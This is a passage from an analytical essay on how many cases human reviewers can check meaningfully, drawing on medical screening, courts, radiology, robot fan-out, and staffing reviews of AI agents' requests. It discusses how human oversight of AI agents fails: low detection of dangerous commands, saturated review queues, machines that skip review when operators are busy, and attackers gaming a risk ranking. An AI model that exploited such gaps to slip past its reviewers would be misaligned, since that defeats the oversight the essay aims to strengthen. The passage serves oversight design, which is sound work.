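The average workload rose from about 88 slides a day to 118, and the time per slide fell from 5.0 minutes to 3.7. Screeners examined the whole slide in 25% of cases before the increase and 20% after. The share of abnormal cases they missed rose from 3.8% to 7.0%, but the counts were small (11 and 21 cases) and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

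Elsheikh and colleagues also reported that the share of slides called abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. The size of this fall is uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. For the final phase, one table lists 267 abnormal slides out of 3,107 (8.6%) and another lists 300 (9.7%).

The screeners' own accounts make it more plausible that speed made their screening worse. They said they had begun to treat borderline changes as normal and to ignore subtle signs that would usually have led them to examine the whole slide. Sometimes they could not remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They also said they thought less about the patients and could not have kept up the pace routinely. However, there were only three screeners, and they knew they were in a study. The fast phases also always came last, so tiredness from earlier weeks may have contributed.

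The final pace would probably be legal today. Since 2010, regulators have counted a slide as half a slide if the screener checks only the selected areas, and as one and a half if the screener then examines the whole slide. By this count, the average rose from about 66 slides a day to 83. In the last phase, the screeners spent 6.7 hours a day at the microscope, and the limit for that many hours is about 84 slides.

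In 2011 the American Society of Cytopathology recommended daily limits of seven hours of screening and a laboratory average of 70 slides by the new count. Elsheikh (2015) gives an example in which 70 counted slides represent 100 actual slides, 20 of them examined in full, for an average of 4.2 minutes per actual slide. A second study of three screeners had reached similar results with another device. Elsheikh co-wrote both studies and a review that supported the recommendations, so the evidence comes largely from one group. Elsheikh (2012) presented the recommendations to a federal advisory committee, but they remain voluntary.

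### Why the right pace depends on the mix of cases

Federal rules also require screeners to take a proficiency test, which allows two hours for ten slides, or 12 minutes each. Consumer groups sued because the law calls for testing, as far as practicable, under normal working conditions. A district court agreed in 1995, but an appeals court reversed that ruling the next year.

In the meantime, the government proposed cutting the test to 45 minutes but defended the longer time in the Department of Health and Human Services' *CLIA Program; Cytology Proficiency Testing* (1995). It argued that up to 80% of the test slides could be abnormal, compared with about 5% in the working conditions on which the 100-slide limit was based, and that abnormal slides may take much longer to classify.

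These figures imply a time for each kind of slide. Let n be the minutes for a normal slide and a the minutes for an abnormal one:

0.95n + 0.05a = 4.8

0.2n + 0.8a = 12

Solving for the two times gives about 4.3 minutes for a normal slide and 14 for an abnormal one. The department wrote that abnormal cases could make up as much as 25% of a laboratory's work. At that share, the average slide would take 6.7 minutes, and a screener could read only about 71 in eight hours. Both official rates are rules rather than measurements, so the exact times mean little. But if abnormal slides do take longer, a single daily limit gives too little time to screeners who get the most abnormal slides.

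### Annual targets for disability judges

Administrative law judges at the Social Security Administration decide disputed claims for disability benefits. In October 2007, the agency's chief judge set a goal of 500 to 700 "legally sufficient" decisions a year for each judge, to reduce a backlog. At the time, 56% of the judges were deciding fewer than 500. A judge who meets the goal working 250 eight-hour days a year has 2.9 to 4 hours per case to read the file, hold the hearing and produce the decision.

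The judges' union sued in 2013, claiming that the goal was really a quota, enforced through discipline. Ohlemacher (2013), in *Judges sue Social Security over case 'quotas'*, reported the union's claim that judges sometimes awarded benefits they might otherwise have denied, just to finish faster. An award takes less work than a denial because the claimant has no reason to challenge it in court. Time pressure would therefore favour the applicant, as it does at the patent office.

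The union lost *Association of Administrative, et al v. Carolyn Colvin*. Posner (2015) accepted for the sake of argument that the goal was a quota and that it led to more awards. He compared the judges to workers on a poultry line who leave more bone in the chicken when the conveyor belt speeds up. In his view, such a side effect lowers the quality of the work but does not illegally interfere with a judge's independence. He added that a much harsher rule, such as a 15-minute limit on hearings, might violate claimants' right to due process.

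Posner noted evidence that the judges who decide the most cases also award benefits more often. This doesn't show that speed caused the awards, because generous judges would also finish sooner if awards are quicker to write. The court did not have to decide whether 500 cases was a reasonable number. The agency had chosen that number to clear a backlog, and the Justice Department later set a quota for immigration judges for much the same reason.

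### Errors on busy radiology shifts

No federal rule limits how many scans a US radiologist may read in a day, but researchers have looked for a point at which errors increase. Hanna and colleagues (2018) analysed 2.9 million examinations from a company whose radiologists read scans remotely. Major errors were associated with longer shifts and higher volumes, although busy shifts may also bring more difficult cases.

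A volume limit needs evidence that the error rate rises with volume, not just the number of errors per shift. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, senior doctors checked 993 scans that trainees had read over 21 overnight shifts, an average of 47 per shift. They disagreed with 14.5% of the reports, or 6.9 per shift, and 5.6% of the reports had a discrepancy serious enough to affect treatment. If the trainees had read twice as many scans just as accurately, the errors per shift would still have doubled.

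Night work alone does not always raise the share of reports that need correction. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* covers 8,338 emergency reports by 14 junior radiologists. Senior colleagues corrected 25.1% of the daytime reports and 21.9% of the night-time ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Any workload limit based on errors would also depend on what counts as an error. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites an average error rate of 3% to 5% in daily practice but 30% in studies that look back at old scans. A hospital that allowed no more than 5% errors could therefore find the same radiologist's pace acceptable or far too fast, depending on which measure it used.

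### Three ways to set a norm

The simplest way to set a workload norm is a time study, in which staff record how long each task takes. Courts use the averages to estimate how many judges they need. In June 2023, staff in 15 Minnesota counties timed nearly 9,000 hearings, which lasted eight minutes on average, according to the Minnesota State Court Administrator's Office's *Resources and Practices Time Study* (2024). Family hearings averaged 21 minutes and minor civil hearings four. The study was meant to compare remote and in-person hearings, and it didn't measure whether eight minutes was enough.

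If a court did treat such an average as the time a hearing needs, it could turn an overloaded practice into a standard. Suppose ten judges each have 400 minutes a day for 500 hearings between them. Each hearing gets eight minutes, and the formula for staffing gives

judges needed = hearings × minutes per hearing / minutes per judge = 500 × 8 / 400 = 10

If the number of hearings then doubles and the court hires nobody, the judges have to cut each hearing to four minutes. A new time study records four minutes, and the formula again gives ten judges (1,000 × 4 / 400). However rushed the hearings become, the court will appear fully staffed. Asking the judges whether they had enough time can help, but people who have only ever worked at a fast pace may think it normal.

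An expert panel avoids this problem by estimating how long the work should take. The *National Public Defense Workload Study* (2023), by Pace, Brink, Lee and Hanlon, used a panel of 33 criminal defence lawyers to estimate how long it takes to represent someone who cannot afford a lawyer. The panel estimated 13.8 hours for a low-level misdemeanor and 248 hours for most murder cases. A lawyer working 2,080 hours a year could handle about 151 of these misdemeanors. A 1973 national standard set the maximum at 400 misdemeanors a year, or 5.2 hours each, but that figure did not come from a study of the work involved.

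The panel's estimates are recommendations that states can ignore, and a panel can set a standard that no government will pay for. Defence lawyers know the work best, but they have an interest in smaller caseloads. Nobody has measured how much worse clients fare when a lawyer spends ten hours instead of 13.8.

Error studies, like the one with the three screeners, measure quality directly. But they require someone to establish the right answer for each case, which is expensive for slides and often impossible for court decisions. They may also show a gradual decline in quality rather than a safe threshold.

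| Task | Limit, target or observed pace | Minutes per case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening Pap smears, US law | At most 100 slides in 24 hours | 4.8 | Officials' judgment; enforced by inspectors |
| Screening Pap smears, professional advice | Laboratory average of at most 70 counted slides in seven hours | 6 | Error studies and expert judgment; voluntary |
| Deciding disability claims | 500 to 700 a year | 171 to 240 | Agency target to reduce a backlog; enforcement disputed |
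| Defending low-level misdemeanors, 1973 standard | At most 400 a year | 312 | Commission's judgment; advisory |
| Defending low-level misdemeanors, 2023 study | About 151 a year | 828 | Expert panel; advisory |
| Court hearings in Minnesota | No limit | 8 (observed) | Time study |
| Trainees' overnight scans | No limit; 47 per shift observed | About 15 if a shift lasts 12 hours | Audit of errors |

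None of these limits or targets specifies a detection rate. Moriarty argued that laboratories should first choose the accuracy they want, then set the number of slides to achieve it. If screeners could find 95% of abnormal cases only by reading no more than 40 slides a day, a laboratory that wanted that rate would have to set its limit at 40, well under half the legal maximum.

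## Calculating how many decisions one person can review in a day

A manager who wants to set a daily limit the way Moriarty suggested for Pap smears has to start from a detection rate and work back to a number of cases. The manager needs to estimate how many cases a reviewer can get through in a working day, how long cases will wait for review, and how many of the bad ones the reviewer will catch at that pace.

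### How many cases fit into a day

Let H be the hours a reviewer is on duty, u the share of that time free for review, and t the minutes an adequate review takes. The number of cases per day is then

N = 60Hu / t

A reviewer who works eight hours, with 70% of that time available for review, has 336 minutes for cases. That is enough for about 1,000 cases at 20 seconds each, 112 at three minutes, 16 at 20 minutes, or two at two hours.

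Research on people who control automated vehicles gives the 70% figure some support. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Nobody has shown that the same threshold applies to someone reading loan files or warrants. The 70% figure is also far too high for people who review as a side task. A programmer who can spare 10% of an eight-hour day for permission prompts has 48 minutes, enough for 87 prompts at 33 seconds each.

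Of the three inputs, t matters most and is the hardest to establish. Raising u from 70% to 90% increases the number of cases by only 29%, while halving t doubles it. A time study like the one in Minnesota's courts measures how long people take, which may be less than an adequate review needs. Reviewing an AI agent's work may take much longer than it appears to. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that the details of an agent's work are dense, lengthy, and spread across components that can change or disappear. If a request that looks like a 20-second decision takes 20 minutes to reconstruct, the daily number of cases falls from about 1,000 to 16.

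### Why a full schedule causes long delays

The formula assumes that a case is always ready when the reviewer is. Real cases arrive irregularly, and a reviewer with nothing to do at ten o'clock can't save those minutes for three o'clock, when five cases arrive together. The simplest queueing model has one reviewer, requests that arrive at random, and review times that vary randomly (following an exponential distribution) around an average of t. If ρ is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy, the average time from a request's arrival to the decision is

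W = t / (1 − ρ)

With ten-minute reviews, a request takes 20 minutes on average, including the wait, if the reviewer is busy 50% of the time. At 70% it takes 33 minutes, at 90% it takes 100, and at 95% it takes 200. Going from 90% to 95% adds less than 6% to the number of cases decided but doubles the delay. At 100% the average delay grows without limit.

The first formula leaves 30% of the day free, but this keeps delays short only if the reviewer can use that time when requests pile up. If meetings and breaks fill it, a reviewer with 33 ten-minute cases a day has almost no slack.

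Delays this long give everyone a reason to shorten reviews. If the reviewer who is busy 95% of the time takes eight minutes per case instead of ten, they are busy only 76% of the time, and the average request takes 33 minutes instead of 200. Cutting review time by 20% therefore cuts the delay by 83%, which looks like a large improvement to a manager who tracks only delays. TD Bank's plan to make its alert reviews less rigorous during a backlog fits this incentive. The studies of patent examiners and appeals courts show that outcomes change when people have less time per case, but none of them followed a single queue to see whether reviewers speed up as it lengthens.

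Once requests arrive faster than people can review them, the backlog grows every day until reviews get shorter, cases go unread or the organisation hires more staff. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review then becomes nominal if people can easily submit more AI output while review capacity grows slowly. The paper proposes limiting how much enters the queue. It also warns against relying on judgements of content to decide what to let in, because an AI system making those judgements can make the same kinds of mistake that review is meant to catch, while people making them use up the time that the limit was meant to save. The paper doesn't test its argument experimentally, but the queueing formula supports its premise that reviewers can't clear a permanent overload by working through it in order.

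Machines that can detect how busy the reviewer is may also stop requesting review. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) models robots that decide whether to interrupt a busy operator or continue without help, to reduce the team's idle time. This is sensible when a robot only needs advice, but in a queue meant to stop harmful actions, it would remove the check at the busiest times.

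### Capacity at a stated detection rate

A reviewer can meet the time formula and keep the queue short while missing most of the bad cases. Capacity therefore has to include quality. Let d(N) be the detection rate that seeded tests show when someone reviews N cases a day. For a required detection rate D, review capacity is the largest N for which

d(N) ≥ D

Suppose tests show that a reviewer catches 92% of planted cases at 20 cases a day, 85% at 40 and 74% at 60. The highest tested volume that meets an 80% target is 40 cases a day, and the highest that meets a 90% target is 20. These limits apply even if the time formula would allow 112 cases a day.

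In Anthropic's test of coding agents, testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so shorter sessions would not have come close to an 80% target. People might do better with one prompt a week, but the experiment didn't test that. A limit on the number of decisions therefore can't define meaningful review by itself.

For *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) collected about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approved or denied an AI agent's commands against the clock. The average player caught 66% of the threats. Each play averaged only about ten decisions, and about a third of the commands were threats, so neither long sessions nor rare threats can explain the misses. Time pressure might explain them. The players were also volunteers whose skills nobody checked.

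The detection rate in the game also depended on the kind of threat. Players missed only 11.7% of the most obviously destructive commands, so they would have met an 80% detection target if the game had contained only those. A capacity figure is therefore meaningful only if readers know which kinds of bad case the reviewer has to catch.

The calculation also needs a limit on wrong rejections, because someone who rejects everything catches every threat at any volume. In the game, 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

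Measuring capacity this way can take a long time. If a reviewer catches all of 14 planted cases, a manager can be 95% confident that the reviewer's true detection rate is above 80%, since someone with a true rate of 80% would catch all 14 only about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044). If planted cases make up 1% of the queue, the reviewer must get through 1,400 cases to see 14 of them. That takes less than three weeks at 112 cases a day, but 700 working days at two a day. It is therefore hardest to test an individual reviewer on the slowest decisions, which are often the most serious. Combining results from many reviewers is faster but can hide a weak one.

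Reviewers' confidence is not a reliable measure of how well they review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of the particular fault. More time would help such reviewers only if they used it for different checks.

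### Proposals for measuring capacity at work

In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) examine failures that include oversight becoming saturated faster than people can intervene. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes three measures that could reveal this: the median review time compared with the time available for the decision, the number of cases waiting in the queue, and the share of seeded faults that reviewers catch. Using all three makes it harder to hide rushed reviews, which would shrink the queue but should also show up in the other two measures.

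An organisation can apply one of the paper's conditions before it creates a queue. If a decision is needed sooner than a competent reviewer could make it, the action should run within preset limits instead of waiting for individual approval. A reviewer who has ten seconds for a decision that takes ten minutes can't check it properly, even if it is the only case that day.

The paper also recommends comparing how often reviewers override the software with how often the software is known to be wrong. Suppose audits show that it is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers override it in 0.5%. Even if every override is correct, they catch at most a tenth of its errors. An override rate of 5% wouldn't show that reviewers are catching the errors, though, because they could be overriding cases the software got right.

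All of these proposals still require local measurements. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on overseeing AI either tests narrow, mostly artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. An organisation therefore can't look up the right review time or the detection curve for its own queue.

### Fan-out: supervising several machines

Robotics researchers have studied a related staffing problem since the early 2000s. Their measure, fan-out (FO), is the number of machines that one person can control effectively:

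FO = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance drops too far. Interaction time (IT) is how long each intervention takes. If a machine runs for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, one person can attend to seven machines in each 35-minute cycle.

This is a best case in which each machine needs help just as the person finishes with another. If running and intervention times vary randomly around the same averages, the standard queueing calculation for seven machines gives an average wait of about eight minutes before each five-minute intervention, even though the person is idle 18% of the time. Such waits can occur even when the average load is low. *Reverse to Advance*, a 2026 robotics paper, estimates that ten robots would occupy one operator 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, but notes that these averages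 put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

In 2004, Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested the idea with a simulated search. Groups of eight people raced to find ten targets in a maze, and each had 18 robots available. Players kept an average of about 1.5 robots active when using the simplest type, and about five when the robots could plan a route around obstacles. Dividing the time a robot stayed active by the number of active robots gave similar results for all three robot types, as the formula predicts if interventions take equally long.

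The support is indirect, because Olsen and Wood couldn't measure interaction time, which people spend mostly thinking. They calculated it from the formula they were testing. The formula also fit poorly for the simplest robots when a smaller screen forced players to scroll. Neglect times measured in advance were too high, because players often stepped in before a robot got stuck or didn't trust it with a long route. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to measuring how long robots stayed active during the task.

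Later experiments found that the formula tends to be too optimistic. Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time, WT, to the time that each intervention takes:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

In the earlier example, a five-minute wait reduces fan-out from seven to four. In an experiment where 12 people each supervised four simulated attack drones, including waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. Most of the waiting happened because the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, and predicted capacity still fell by 36%. Only three people used each version, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the percentages.

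In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found that the two most common models of fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage at once, both predicted too many robots. They trace part of the overestimate to a confusion in the idea of neglect time, which can mean either how long a robot can run by itself or how long a person thinks it can. The first sets an upper limit on fan-out, but the second determines when the person returns to the robot. The more the two times differ, the further actual fan-out falls below the limit.

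Interaction time also varies. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, point out that each additional machine gives the operator more to remember, which makes every intervention harder. If interventions in the earlier example take eight minutes instead of five, fan-out falls below five. A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo suggests that operators may be more effective when they work below maximum capacity.

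Designers still use the formula for a first estimate. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a drone-control system, used it to choose the fleet sizes for its study, after timing interventions in three pilot studies. Replanning a route took about 51 seconds and taking manual control about 38.

For AI agents, fan-out has the same weakness as the time formula, because it counts any intervention as a success. If an agent works for 30 minutes and its user approves the next step in one second, fan-out is 1,801. Fan-out is useful for safety only if interaction time is the time a reviewer needs to meet the required detection rate. Neglect times may also be short for now. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

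### Staffing for 30,000 agents

Anthropic said that about 30,000 agents had run at once on one internal platform. Suppose each agent makes one consequential request a day, and each request takes ten minutes to review. A reviewer with 336 minutes a day can handle 33.6 requests, so the organisation would need 30,000 / 33.6, or about 893 reviewers. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Reviewers needed each day |
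|---|---|
| None | 893 |
| Ten requests per agent per day | 8,929 |
| Only one request in ten goes to a person | 90 |
| Two minutes per review | 179 |
| Thirty minutes per review | 2,679 |
| Half of each day free for review | 1,250 |
| 90% of each day free for review | 695 |
| Six hours on duty instead of eight | 1,191 |

Plausible changes to working hours alter the result by less than half, while changes to the number of requests or the review time can alter it tenfold. The organisation needs 893 reviewers at work on a given day, so if the agents run every day of the year and each reviewer works 220 days, it has to employ about 1,480.

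If several hundred reviewers shared one queue, requests would wait much less time than they would for a single, equally busy reviewer, because someone is nearly always about to finish a case. The reviewers could be busy 95% of the time without causing long delays, although their attention might suffer. This advantage depends on requests arriving independently. If a failed server makes thousands of agents request the same permission at once, even a large team will fall behind.

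The share of requests that people need to review depends on the agents as well as the rules. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a measure called READY, which estimates how much human review a system needs to reach a chosen level of reliability. To reach 76% reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its work and another needed 29.6%, although their accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. If those shares applied to the 30,000 requests, the first system would need 350 reviewers and the second 265.

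These staffing figures are valid only if ten minutes is enough to catch the required share of harmful requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, or 30 a day. If reviewers catch 80% of them, six get through. If they catch 17%, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, about 25 get through, and hiring more people to share the same work reduces that number only if the lighter load improves detection.

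The organisation could instead have several people review each request and block it if any of them objects. If each catches 17% and their errors are independent, two reviewers catch 31%, and it takes nine to exceed 80%. That would require about 8,000 reviewers a day, and harmless requests would be blocked more often. The reviewers' errors probably wouldn't be independent, because all nine would see the same prompt.

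## What keeps review meaningful at high volume

An organisation that can't hire thousands of reviewers can still change which cases its reviewers see and how they decide. Hospitals have long made such changes, starting with switching off some of the alerts that doctors override.

### Removing and sorting alerts

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center stopped showing staff drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity, leaving only the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after the change. The share of orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, but acceptance rose only from 5.3% to 7.4%. If the extra alerts had been causing fatigue, staff should have accepted more of the other kinds of alerts once they were gone. Instead, staff accepted 7.7% of duplicate order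 alerts both before and after, and their acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

Even for interaction alerts, the higher acceptance rate may not mean that staff read them more closely. Among orders with a single alert, staff accepted 398 of 19,217 interaction alerts before the change (2.1%) and 175 of 4,461 afterwards (3.9%). The earlier figures don't separate severe alerts from intermediate ones. If staff had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate alerts would have produced the same rise without changing anyone's behaviour. Staff also cancelled fewer than half as many orders in response to interaction alerts after the change, and some of the cancellations that no longer happened may have been ones that protected patients.

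Choosing alerts for a particular setting seems to work better. In a trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, doctors saw alerts only for drug interactions that were high-risk for intensive care patients. The units switched to these alerts in random order, and patients then received 12% fewer high-risk combinations after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* lists the trial among the few studies in which patients benefited, as their stays in intensive care were shorter. But four of the units had not used interaction alerts before, so part of the benefit may come from adding good alerts rather than removing bad ones.

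One faulty rule can cause many of the alerts. At a teaching hospital described in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, a single combination of blood thinners produced 49.8% of 38,409 "very severe" alerts. The software also checked for overlapping drugs over too long a period. Correcting such a rule could remove many alerts without hiding a real danger.

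Hospitals can also sort alerts by severity instead of removing them. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared a hospital that sorted its alerts with one that did not. According to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, staff accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that sorted them and 34% at the other. The software may have prevented staff from proceeding, since a clearer display alone is unlikely to produce perfect acceptance.

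### Hard stops and the trial that ended early

A soft stop warns the doctor, while a hard stop blocks the order. In 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began a trial of an alert that fell between the two, which they published in 2010. The alert covered prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that can cause dangerous bleeding. According to Penn Medicine, the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to this system or to the hospital's usual pharmacist intervention.

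Clinicians shown the near-hard stop did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of 148 alerts in the other group. But the university's ethics board ended the trial after about six months because four patients had not received a drug they needed on time. None of the four was harmed, but International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days.

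That is one delay for about every 28 orders that clinicians did not re-enter. The trial measured what clinicians ordered, not how many bleeds the block prevented, so it can't show whether the benefit outweighed the delays. The ethics board had at first rejected the study because it believed the block was so obviously effective that denying it to a control group would be unethical.

A hard stop changes the default outcome, so a busy doctor who does the minimum now leaves the patient untreated. That is safer only if most of the blocked orders are wrong. Strom said that about 300 patients a year at the hospitals received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

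Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) reviewed 32 studies for *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*. Hard stops worked better than soft ones in three of the four direct comparisons, but 11 studies reported unintended consequences. Staff may also find ways around hard stops, and ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023) recommends involving doctors and pharmacists in the design to make this less likely. Hard stops are therefore best kept for a few clearly dangerous orders, with a fast way past them in an emergency.

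### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports run seeded tests all day. At many checkpoints, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag. When the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately reveals whether the threat was artificial, and the screener then checks the bag again without it. Many countries require this, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

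Permanent testing also makes targets more common, which should reduce the tendency to miss targets when they are rare. At the European airport that Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, 2.9% of images contained a planted threat. Because the planting never stops, the results don't overstate how well screeners do in ordinary work, as those of a one-off test would.

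Buser and colleagues tested whether the scores reflect real ability by comparing about 1.2 million responses to planted images by 728 screeners with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher scores were more likely to catch the real items, but the screeners caught only 79% of these items overall, less than their scores on planted images would suggest. Some planted images look artificial, and screeners may have learned to recognise others, since the airport said it replaced at least 10% of the images a year.

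The study could not measure false alarms, so its scores would not show whether a screener raised the alarm too often. Sorting screeners roughly into better and worse also took about 100 planted images. With images planted in 2.9% of cases, reaching that number takes about 3,450 bags.

Planted images can also show when people need a break. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, cites a study in which busy screeners' detection rate began to fall after ten minutes, first by 2% and then faster.

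### Second readers

A second reader helps only by catching what the first one missed. At the hospital with the blood thinner alerts, pharmacists checked some of the alerts that doctors had overridden. They recommended a change in 3.2% of those cases, and doctors accepted 79.2% of the recommendations, so pharmacists read about 40 overrides for each accepted change. That may be worthwhile for very severe interactions, but almost nothing in the pharmacist's queue is wrong. The figures don't show how many bad overrides the pharmacists missed.

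As with the chain of reviewers for military strikes, a second reader adds little if they make the same mistakes as the first. An organisation can make the two readers' errors more independent by hiding the first decision from the second reader and giving them different evidence, such as a recent image of a proposed target.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's advice

Another remedy is to ask reviewers for their own answer before showing them the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar designs with 199 people who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Participants followed wrong advice less often when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or request it than when it appeared immediately with an explanation. They still followed wrong advice fairly often, and they disliked the designs that helped most.

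Evidence from hospitals is less encouraging. In the United States, regulators approved early mammography software on the condition that radiologists read the images unaided before looking at the software's marks. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared about 500,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. The study was not randomised, the software was much weaker than today's, and some radiologists may have looked at the marks first. But the study shows that requiring reviewers to look unaided first doesn't guarantee better decisions.

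The method also saves no time, because the reviewer has to judge every case without the machine's help. Under pressure, people can enter a careless first answer and then copy the machine's. A manager can still check whether the recorded first answers are better than guesses.

### The same time spent on fewer cases

Ranking cases by risk lets a reviewer spend longer on the most suspicious ones. Suppose a reviewer has 10,000 seconds (about two hours and 47 minutes) for a queue of 500 cases, ten of them harmful. If the reviewer spends 20 seconds on every case and detects 15% of the harmful ones, they catch 1.5 of the ten on average.

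The reviewer could instead read only the 50 highest-ranked cases for 200 seconds each. If those 50 include six of the ten harmful cases and the reviewer catches 80% of those six, the detection rate for the whole queue is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. Harmful cases would also make up 12% of what the reviewer reads instead of 2%, which should help the reviewer stay attentive.

The result depends heavily on the ranking:

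| Share of harmful cases in the top 50 | Share of all harmful cases caught |
|---|---|
| 60% | 48% |
| 30% | 24% |
| 19% | 15%, the same as reading everything quickly |
| 10% (random ranking) | 8% |
| 0% | 0% |

Ranking helps if the share of harmful cases it places in the top 50 is greater than the detection rate for quick reading divided by the rate for slow reading, here 15 / 80, or 18.75%. A useless ranking would roughly halve detection. An attacker who knows how the ranking works could lower detection further by keeping harmful cases out of the top 50.

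The extra time also has to improve detection enough. If reading for 200 seconds raised detection only to 25%, as might happen when the screen doesn't show the relevant facts, reviewers using even the good ranking would catch no more than if they read everything quickly.

Someone has to read some of the other 450 cases to learn how good the ranking is. If four of them are harmful, a random sample of 50 would contain none of the four about 62% of the time, so one clean sample is weak evidence that the ranking works. If five of the 50 daily reviews went to random low-ranked cases, the reviewer would see about four or five harmful ones in 100 days. U.S. Bank took such samples but stopped when the results showed that the bank needed more staff.

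### Letting the machine go first

The best evidence for combining software and people in this way comes from breast screening in Sweden. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported results from MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software scored the images first, then two radiologists read the highest-risk ones and one radiologist read the rest. Screening detected 29% more cancers in the second group with 44% fewer readings, and false alarms were about as common in both groups.

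A person still read every image in that trial. Systems that decide the easy cases alone are riskier, because nobody sees the cases that the machine confidently clears by mistake. Having a person review every case isn't always better, since Anthropic's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than its testers did. But as with a bank's alert queue, planted test cases reveal what the filter misses only if they are added before the filter runs.

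The cases left for people are also harder than the average case before automation, so each one takes longer to review. Reviewers may become less able to judge them, too. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites research showing that automating part of a task can make the rest harder and weaken people's skills.

### What the law means by meaningful review

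Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject the output and stop the system. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must generally verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has delayed them until December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

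In guidance under European data protection law, the EU's former advisory body called for human involvement that is more than "a token gesture," and the UK regulator says that rubber-stamping does not turn an automated decision into a human one. Under the guidance, reviewers should consider all the relevant information and have the authority to change the result. Green notes that the guidance also treats very frequent agreement with the software as a sign that the decision is really automated. Frequent agreement is a poor test for the same reason that approval rates are.

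Some US states have passed rules aimed at insurance denials like Cigna's. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional, not software, to deny care as medically unnecessary. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgment. Under that rule, an insurer would have a hard time defending a director who signed off 50 unopened files in ten seconds, but might have little trouble defending one who opened each file for half a minute.

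None of these rules sets a minimum time per case, a maximum number of cases a day or a required detection rate. California sets deadlines for insurers' decisions, which limit how long a review may take but not how short it may be. Lawmakers have good reason not to fix a time, because adequate review can take seconds for one kind of case and hours for another. A required detection rate would avoid that problem, and the EU already uses one for airport screeners, who must have extra training if they find too few planted threats. Lawmakers could ask for similar tests wherever an organisation can plant realistic bad cases without hurting anyone.

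### Does human oversight make bad systems acceptable?

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone follows them. He surveyed 41 laws and policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

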